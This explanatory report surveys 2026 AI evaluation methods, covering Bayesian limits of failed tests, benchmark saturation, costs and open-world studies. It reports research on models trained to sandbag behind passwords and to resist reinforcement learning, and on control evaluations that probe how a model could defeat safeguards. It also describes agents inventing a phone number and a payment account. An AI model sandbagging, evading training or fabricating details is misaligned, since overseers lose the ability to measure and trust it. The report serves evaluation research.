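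By then METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough, since the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen. Chan expects that, if progress continues at this pace, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models. New benchmarks can postpone this, but they are becoming slower and more expensive to make.

Chan also points out that an accurate test will eventually stop being reassuring, because models will really have the abilities it tests for. This problem would remain even if every test brought out everything a model could do, whereas Barnett and Thiergart worry that tests miss abilities.

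Developers would then have to argue that safeguards and monitoring would stop a model from causing serious harm even though it has the ability to. Evaluators can also test that claim with a control evaluation, in which people devise ways for a model to defeat its safeguards and the evaluators check whether the model could carry them out. Chan told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such tests.

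### Failures are still evidence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden ability exists. Nor do these arguments show that a failed test tells us nothing, or that a dangerous ability is probably hidden somewhere.

Whether testing can rule an ability out depends largely on the standard of proof. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguishes two standards. One is a strict guarantee, almost a mathematical proof, that no future elicitation technique will make the model behave in a certain way. The other is a range of likely abilities, with an agreed threshold that the top of the range must not cross. Barnett and Thiergart have a strong case against the guarantee, but evaluators may still be able to give a probability.

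An invented example shows how this works. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can do something dangerous. If it can, each independent attempt to bring out the ability succeeds 60% of the time and fails 40% of the time. If it can't, every attempt fails. After three failures, Bayes' rule gives

P(ability exists) = 0.3 × 0.4³ / (0.3 × 0.4³ + 0.7) ≈ 2.7%

So three failures reduce the probability from 30% to under 3%, which is strong evidence by most standards.

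Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all the attempts share a blind spot. For example, the evaluators may never have given the model a tool it needs. If they do share one, every attempt fails even if the model has the ability. The chance that a model with the ability fails all three attempts is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4³, or about 25%, and the probability that the ability exists falls only to about 10%.

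| Failed attempts | Probability of the ability, no shared blind spot | With a 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 14.6% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 7.9% |

With the blind spot, no number of further attempts can bring the probability below about 8%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the attempts could never have worked, and repeating them does not reduce it.

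Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a general formula for calculations of this kind:

new odds = old odds × ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Here q₁ is the chance that one attempt produces the alarming result if the model is dangerous, q₀ is that chance if the model is acceptably safe, and n is the number of independent attempts. In the example without a blind spot, q₁ is 0.6 and q₀ is 0. A method that often raises the alarm isn't necessarily a good one. If it raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single quiet result divides the odds of danger by nine. If the rate for dangerous models stays at 90% but the rate for safe ones is 85%, five quiet results together divide the odds by slightly less than nine.

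The numbers in the formula are hard to find. To measure q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model they already know has the ability, so they can count how often their method reveals it. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Evaluators can also easily overstate n. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, basing each on the reply to the last, has made one attempt, and a second would require starting again with a different expert or a fresh random seed. If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, all the attempts can miss the ability for the same reason.

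Rare behaviour is even harder to rule out. AdvBench is a widely cited set of 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. If evaluators want to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 harmless answers lower the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the odds by less than a quarter. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

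A failure to elicit an ability can therefore be strong evidence that a model lacks it, if evaluators have measured how often their method works and have varied their attempts. Barnett and Thiergart go too far in denying this. But evaluators must rely mostly on judgement to estimate the chance that their attempts share a blind spot, and a positive control built from an older model may not reveal how a new one differs. A remaining 8% probability that the model has the ability may also be acceptable if the potential harm is minor, but far too high if the ability could help someone make a biological weapon.

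### What fine-tuning and a model's internals add

In the example, repeating one kind of attempt still leaves an 8% probability that the model has the ability, so evaluators gain more by adding a different kind. Suppose they also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task, and this method has its own 20% chance of a blind spot, independent of the first. The chance that both methods have blind spots is 4%, so repeated failures with both can lower the probability of the ability to about 1.7%.

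*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how much fine-tuning helps to detect models that underperform on purpose, or sandbag. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. The team also trained in odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

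Fine-tuning did, however, bring out abilities very well. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in all the underperforming models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which is why the second team found it hard to tell the two groups apart. This hardly matters when setting an upper bound on ability, because evaluators want the model's best performance, whatever was holding it back.

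The demonstration had to come from the same task, since training on other tasks didn't help. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from a password-locked model than from one that underperforms for its own reasons. Both underperforming models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers.

Barnett and Thiergart see a deeper limit, which is that evaluators can't demonstrate something no human knows how to do, such as exploiting a kind of security flaw that nobody has discovered. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations because it rewards a model for its own successes, but it works only if the model occasionally succeeds. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), models that researchers had trained to underperform strategically successfully resisted this kind of training.

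Evaluators can also alter a model without teaching it anything. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. A model that is performing as well as it can gets worse as the noise grows, but one that is underperforming on purpose may get better, probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the skill. When Tice and colleagues told models to underperform, noise raised the scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark tested. They caution that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks, where the skill is more fragile. These results don't contradict Mahran's theorem, because it concerns the behaviour of an unchanged model, and adding noise or fine-tuning changes the model.

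Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise something, such as deception, in the model's internal activity. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tests, and were much more useful than reading transcripts. But the odd habits also triggered the probes in honest models, and the second team didn't know how far to trust them.

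Evidence from a model's internals is also better at revealing an ability than at ruling one out. Mahran shows that if a probe responds differently to two inputs, the model must represent them differently. If the probe responds the same way to both, the model may still tell them apart, unless the probe preserves everything in the representation it reads. Failing to find an ability with probes can still lower the remaining probability that the model has it, as long as probes and ordinary tests don't miss the same things.

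### Not yet, or not at all?

Two large groups of experts accepted much of this case in 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment. They add that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, "does not imply that those risks are low". In May 2026, more than 100 scientists, company employees and officials met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. Their consensus was that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

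The first group describes tests that sometimes miss things. That is compatible with the Bayesian reply, since a risk can be lower after a clean result and still not be low. Under the Singapore wording, today's tests cannot provide an upper bound, though the word "yet" implies that better methods might. The participants called for research into how to bring out rare or suppressed abilities, and pointed to existing work with models that have no refusal training and models whose weights researchers have slightly altered.

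Barnett and Thiergart call the limit fundamental to the way evaluators now measure abilities, and Mahran's theorem gives no reason to expect a purely behavioural solution. The Singapore group's "yet" suggests that the limit may be temporary. These views conflict less than they seem to, because methods that alter a model's weights already go beyond observing how the unchanged model behaves. The Singapore group's view is most plausible for such methods, and for a standard of proof that accepts a small remaining probability that the model has the ability.

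According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

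## The case for evidence from real work

Renewed benchmarks, ability scales and red-teaming all test an AI system in situations that testers have prepared. Some researchers would rather give an agent a real job, such as publishing an app or running a café, and look closely at how it does.

Their main argument is that developers can train a model to pass any task that a benchmark can grade automatically. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, often with a program that rewards successful attempts, and a benchmark's grader is such a program. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, note that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. Even if the developer has not seen the test itself, practice on thousands of similar exercises can make a model excellent at that kind of exercise without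 making it much better at the work the exercises are meant to represent.

Renewing the tests wouldn't fix this, because models can also be trained for any new test with an automatic grader. On this view, general ability can be seen only in open-ended work, where nobody can write the marking scheme in advance. Lee describes such work in an ordinary workplace, where tasks depend on other tasks and other people, it isn't always clear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good.

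Skills that a model learns from gradable tasks may carry over to other work, so the argument doesn't prove that high scores are meaningless. Epoch AI's results with rare programming languages suggest that some skills do carry over. The main disagreement is about how far they do, and settling it requires evidence from outside the benchmarks.

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent that could do a job may fail because a website requires proof that the user is human, and nobody can clear such obstacles by hand for hundreds of tasks. Little money can be spent on each benchmark task, whereas Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, cost about $20,000.

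### How an open-world evaluation works

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations. The agent usually works in a live setting, with real customers or services, on a job that would take a person days or weeks. Each evaluation includes only one or a few such jobs. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading its logs, the record of everything it did. An evaluation can qualify without having all of these features, as the C compiler does even though the agents wrote it in a sealed-off environment.

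CRUX, a project led by researchers at Princeton University, regularly runs evaluations of this kind. Its members state in advance which ability they want to measure, and they rehearse the whole procedure to find faults in the scaffold. They record every human intervention and the reason for it. They also report costs and publish the logs where they can, so that outsiders can check their interpretation of the results.

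The aim is to find the best an agent can do under good conditions, because tasks that are barely possible this year may be common next year. Kapoor and colleagues call this an upper bound on the agent's ability, but a safety evaluator would call it a lower bound, because one failed run doesn't rule the ability out.

### An app that Apple approved

For its first experiment, CRUX asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already covered programming, so the researchers were more interested in the publishing process, which included security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by people the agent could not control. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from any company.

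The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of where to find login details it had already received.

The logs contained details that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. The agent spent only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, it reorganised these checks unprompted and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

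A single success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails half the time would still succeed in half of such experiments. But it is enough to justify a warning, and Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it because anyone who can automate one submission can automate thousands.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

CRUX's next experiment tested whether AI can do AI research, a much harder task. Most such tests measure whether an agent can improve a number, such as the speed of a training program. A few developers have instead sent AI-written papers to scientific conferences, but reviewers there are overworked and inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only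 the one that was accepted.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. They found researchers who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made it public, and gave an agent the paper's central question. Because the paper was not public, the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers, who had spent months on the question, reviewed the agent's work.

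Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. It completed all the engineering without human help, but reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

The team spent more than a hundred hours studying the logs to find out why. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers criticised their drafts dozens of times and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for running costs.

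A poor scaffold could have caused some of these failures. To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its own models, and saw nearly all the same failures. That makes the scaffold a less likely explanation, though this was only one extra run on one paper.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The evaluators had opinions too. In Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the two lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for their position on self-improving AI. They recruited colleagues who don't all share it, and the team still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions.

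The standard was also high, since leading conferences reject most papers by people too. The results show that these agents could not replace a good research team in August 2026. They are less informative about whether agents can do useful parts of the research, and they predate GPT-6 and the latest Claude models.

### Freelance work, a café and a speed contest

Other designs keep the real work but change how evaluators judge it. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients commissioned on freelancing websites. According to Epoch AI, people compare an AI system's work with a human freelancer's. This yields a success rate, which CRUX's case studies can't, but the system never has to deal with a client who changes their mind.

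In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, guesses that Claude Mythos Preview would complete under 20% of the projects in the index, and perhaps under 10%. He made this guess even though METR had just estimated that the model could do 16-hour software tasks. The guess rests on intuition, but it makes his view testable.

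Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on a small office shop run by Claude, and later opened a café that an AI agent owns and operates. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner recalls that Claude sometimes made up the account that customers should pay into. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and it told an Anthropic employee that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. Few benchmark designers would have thought to test for any of this. Profit is an imperfect score for the agent because a café's takings also depend on its location and staff, so someone still has to read the logs to find out what the agent contributed.

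METR used a real project with an automatic score, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR compared how much people and agents have to spend for the same improvement. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. METR then gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

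METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and an agent achieve equal gains. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The best agents had a horizon of about $3,300. The human costs come mainly from interviews with two volunteers and are very uncertain. Even so, agents fell behind as the budget grew, although the contest has the kind of clear score they can train for, so vague goals are not their only difficulty.

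### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

A handful of case studies can't show how often agents succeed at ordinary work, but the companies that build agents have records of it. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) presents some of OpenAI's. An AI classifier reviewed the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, estimating how long each would take a person and looking for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases where this was unclear. Success rates had risen since January, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

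The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. The first two rows of the table give its figures. The last two come from a rough calculation that fits a METR-style curve to those figures, using the middle of each range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
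| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which the curve crosses 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length at which the curve crosses 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

OpenAI's agents can do nearly half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, but they are dependable only on tasks that take about 15 minutes. The curve is flat, so shortening a task raises the chance of success only slowly. The 80% figures are the least certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to.

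Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests for code that runs finished models efficiently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

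OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). This could distort the trend in either direction. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will delegate more suitable tasks, which raises the success rate, but they may also delegate harder ones, which lowers it.

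### How large is the gap?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the company data to argue that the popular charts of AI progress badly misrepresent real work. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the raw data to account for requests that were too vague or impossible and for errors in the agents' tools.

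Naam then used a rule of thumb for converting ECI scores into time horizons to estimate what METR's method would give for models of this strength. The estimates were roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and roughly six hours, 41 times Google's. Neither is a METR measurement. The longest measured 80% horizon Naam mentions is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Converting scores through a second index may therefore have added to the gap, although the models compared are not the same.

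The best reply is that METR timed people who were new to each project, so its hours don't reflect how long an expert would take. Naam cites an estimate that somebody who works with the code every day could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor applies, Naam's gaps shrink from 33 and 41 to about three and four.

The reply is even stronger at 50% success. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that METR now credits GPT-6 Astra with tasks of about a working week. Forty hours is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table, so accounting for a factor of ten would leave less than a twofold difference. But this assumes that the "human" whose time OpenAI's classifier estimated was an insider, and OpenAI's description leaves that unclear.

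Naam finds that the gap is growing, which a fixed conversion between a newcomer's hours and an expert's can't explain. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than an extension of METR's trend would predict. The table suggests something similar. Between March and October, the 80% length hardly moved, while the 50% length grew fast enough to double every five months, not much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports for METR's chart.

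Agents are probably succeeding at long tasks more and more often without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Some of the failures on short tasks probably have little to do with ability, since a researcher may ask for the wrong thing or lose interest halfway. Benchmark designers remove such cases, but they are common in real use, so an estimate of how useful an agent will be should include them.

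### Tasks that need judgment

Length may also be the wrong thing to measure. In METR's November study, by Kinniment and colleagues, models did badly on evaluation-design and philosophy tasks, which depend on judgment. Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the poor results. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer but is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor of CRUX welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

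Results on the pace of progress fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

OpenAI researchers complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close checking. According to Infobae, those who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released only about two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Better training may therefore fix present models' weak judgment, but these results can't show whether it will.

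The evidence on judgment also depends on a few people's assessments. METR's staff decided whether an evaluation was useful to METR, much as CRUX's reviewers marked answers to their own questions. Both groups are well qualified, but another group might have been more generous.

### Does more activity produce more results?

A finished product takes more than success on individual tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity far more than it raised the number of software releases. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks, and AI may not have sped up that work.

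Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same of research because of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest step limits the whole. Suppose that agents can do two thirds of the work in a project and the other third requires human judgment. If agents make their part a hundred times faster, the project takes 0.33 + 0.0067, or about 0.34, of the original time, which makes it less than three times as fast overall.

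Even so, a threefold gain would be enormous, and there is evidence that AI has sped up AI development despite its weakness at open-ended work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a study for which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

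The estimate has clear weaknesses. It uses an index of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. But if METR is roughly right, agents can matter a great deal without doing a researcher's whole job, because people can supply the judgment while agents do most of the other work.

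The same study shows why evaluators can't simply rely on users' own estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

An uplift study measures the effect directly by comparing people who have different AI help. In a pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026, researchers had eight hours to speed up the same training script and were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Random assignment keeps differences in the researchers' skill from systematically favoring one model. However, the task again had an obvious score, the script's speed, so this design measures help with a well-defined problem more easily than help with choosing which problem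 to work on.

### Is the time horizon realistic?

Critics who favour real-world evidence have concentrated on METR's time horizon because it is the best-known measure of AI progress. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

Much of the case comes from METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, agents don't have to deal with other agents, and very few tasks punish a single mistake. METR also rated the tasks for "messiness", and no model in its original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The figure is outdated because those models are from early 2025 or before, but a chart of the messier tasks alone would have looked far less dramatic.

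METR never claimed that its tasks were typical. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR post that introduced the horizon, said that agents couldn't reliably handle even low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that the connection with real-world impact was unclear. Since then METR has added more open-ended tasks and started to measure costs and uplift, which amounts to accepting the criticism.

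Witkin's other objections concern the data:

- **Leaked answers.** About a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. But leaving out METR's public tasks made little difference to most models' horizons.
- **Few people.** Witkin estimates that about three successful attempts determine the human time for each HCAST task, and most of the people came from the professional network of METR's staff. That is too few to fix the length of any single task.
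- **Hourly pay.** METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. But the fastest person on a task also earned a bonus of the full hourly rate times the average duration. On a task that takes two hours on average, an extra hour of dawdling earns one hour's pay and puts a bonus of two hours' pay at risk.

The last two objections cast more doubt on the horizon estimates than on the trend. The objection about realism is more serious because it could affect the trend too. If developers train models on tasks like METR's, the models' horizons on those tasks will grow faster than their ability at other work.

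Marcus objects to the 50% standard. When others worried that Claude Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks, he replied that plenty of room remained for anyone who demanded success rates of 80% or 95%. The company data support him, and METR does publish 80% horizons. Much higher standards are hard to test, however, because three faulty tasks among METR's 228 would keep even a perfect model below 99%. A 50% standard is also still informative for users who check every result.

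Marcus also stresses that the chart covers only software. Most of METR's tasks do involve software, which is a good reason not to assume that a 16-hour horizon covers everything people can do in 16 hours. The company data has the same limitation, since OpenAI's and Google's figures describe AI research, much of which is programming.

### The price of realism

Open-world evaluations lack most of what makes benchmarks useful for ranking models. With one or two runs each, luck can easily outweigh the difference between two agents. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, because Apple's reviewers and the internet change from month to month. A later agent may also find an earlier agent's solution online, so giving it the same task wouldn't be a fair comparison.

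These studies are also slow and expensive. The logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Only experts can read them properly, and even they may miss things. CRUX could study only two papers, and within weeks newer models had replaced the one it tested. A platform could perhaps run only a few such studies a year, so it should save them for questions where benchmarks are most likely to mislead.

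Company data are cheaper to collect and cover far more tasks, but only the companies have them, and each decides what counts as a success. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Evidence from real use arrives only after a system is deployed, which may be too late for dangerous abilities. Evaluators can sometimes get it earlier by running the real task themselves, for example by having an agent publish a harmless breathing app in the real App Store. But they can't let an agent attack a real hospital's network to see whether it succeeds.

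## Can hard tests be built as fast as they are used up?

Evidence from real work is slow and expensive to gather, so evaluators still need tests that the best models fail. People who favour continually renewing tests expect to keep writing hard ones. People who want to measure abilities need them too, since ADeLe has few questions above level 5. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that any number of hard tests could show that a model lacks an ability. But developers do use failed tests to argue this when they release a model, and they can't once the model passes every test.

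### How 60 benchmarks aged

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined how well 60 benchmarks still separated the best models. They started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited ones from the research literature. They kept text benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. Those from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five reports. They then searched for more benchmarks of scarce kinds, such as multilingual ones. Their analysis used 14 properties related to saturation, including age, number of questions, language and known faults.

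Their measure of saturation compares the best model with the fifth best:

gap = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−gap²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. A test with 400 questions counts as having 20. If the best model scores 90% on it and the fifth best 85%, the index is 0.79, which they class as high saturation. If all 400 questions counted, the same scores would give an index of 0.01.

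By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were above 0.9. The share depends heavily on the square-root rule. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order barely changed. The estimate that nearly half are highly saturated is therefore imprecise, and the comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more reliable.

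They tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster.

| Suspected cause of faster saturation | What the 60 benchmarks showed |
|---|---|
| Public test data | No meaningful difference from private data |
| Questions only in English | A higher rate, but these benchmarks were 16 months older on average |
| Questions not written by people | Expert-curated tests held up better at similar ages; fully synthetic tests were too new to judge |
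| A closed format, such as multiple choice | No meaningful difference from open answers |
| Age and popularity | 43% saturated among those up to two years old, 55% among those over five; popularity added nothing once age was accounted for |
| Questions built from templates | No significant difference |

The first result is only weak evidence against secret tests because just four of the benchmarks were private, although Akhtar and colleagues say that it rejects the hypothesis. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could still be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study therefore can't show that secrecy doesn't help, though it also gives no reason to think that secrecy alone keeps a test useful.

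The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. Part of the effect of size is built into the index, because more questions mean less noise. Extra questions help only if they are the right difficulty. METR's collection has 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of them, so another 82 like them would add almost no information about the model's ability.

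The 43% figure is the most relevant to the supply of tests, because many benchmarks are saturated before they are two years old. Expert curation may slow this, but leading models have since saturated the first version of ARC-AGI, one of the study's examples of a durable benchmark.

### What longer tasks cost

One way to make a test harder is to make its tasks longer, but then someone has to spend longer doing them to provide a human baseline. METR's Lawrence Chan estimated the cost in early 2026 for 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, with two people timed on each:

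50 tasks × 2 people × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

Chan expected this to cost upwards of a million dollars, or more than $300 an hour. That rate may seem high for wages because METR's human times include only successful attempts, while evaluators also pay for failed ones. At $150 an hour, 3,200 hours cost $480,000. If half of the attempts fail after taking just as long, the evaluators need 6,400 hours and pay $960,000, before the cost of task development and supervision. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Models had saturated it about a year later.

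Evaluators pay to time people once, but they have to pay to run the tasks again for every new model. Two figures give a rough idea of the cost per attempt. CRUX's research agents had $3,000 each for six days of work and spent less than half, or under $1,500. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, or $9,600 over the four working days in a 32-hour task. With four attempts at each of 50 tasks, one model would cost about $300,000 at the first price and $1.9 million at the second. Neither price comes from an evaluation with 32-hour tasks, but even at the lower one, a platform would spend more on running four models than on Chan's human baselines.

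Developers can easily afford this. The OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day, or about a million dollars' worth in 44 days. Universities and small evaluation groups have much less to spend, so high costs could leave the hardest tests under the control of the companies with the most to gain from the results.

### A year of building for eight months of use

Time is a harder constraint. A team that needs a year to build a test has to design it for models that don't exist yet. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours, as METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and horizons double every four months, which is slower than METR's recent trend. After a year, the horizon is 96 hours. If the team wants its longest tasks to be four times that length, those tasks have to take a person 384 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. The horizon reaches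 that length after two more doublings, which is only eight months after the test is finished.

Timing two successful human attempts at each of fifty such tasks would take 38,400 hours of work, 12 times Chan's figure. A team could avoid a gap between tests by starting on the next one early, but on this trend the human hours needed for each suite would still grow eightfold every year. Chan's example, a suite of 32-hour tasks, would already be too easy to find GPT-6 Astra's limit if METR now credits the model with completing tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal reported.

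METR has had trouble building hard tasks as fast as models solve them. Its January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but Lee noted that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks the next month. METR's next big update came in November. Three internal Anthropic models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

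Evaluators can save most of the human hours by estimating how long tasks take, as METR often does, but these estimates may be too rough to show whether a particular model is above or below a safety threshold.

### Hard tests that aren't long

Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, which draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. Its tasks are personal errands in a setting with emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and phishing messages. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it completed all three identical runs in fewer than half of cases. Agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time.

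This supports Burnham's view that everyday frustration with AI is a good source of tests. People create new interactions every day, and a specialist shouldn't need to spend weeks setting a baseline for these tasks. But they still cost money to run. ShellBench's researchers tested models in several scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold mattered more for stronger models. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one scaffold and lost to it in another. Three runs in each of five scaffolds means 15 attempts per task, which is affordable for errands but would be far too expensive for month-long projects.

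Tests like ShellBench are also much better at showing that a model is unreliable than at showing the most it can do. An unreliable model is a poor assistant for a family that needs it to remember the school run every time, but it could still help someone break into a network, because the attacker may need it to succeed only once.

### Can AI write the tests?

If AI systems could write good tests, the supply of tests might grow as fast as the systems improve. AI systems already do part of this work for MathArena and CUA-SEE, but people chose what the tests would cover and checked at least some of the results.

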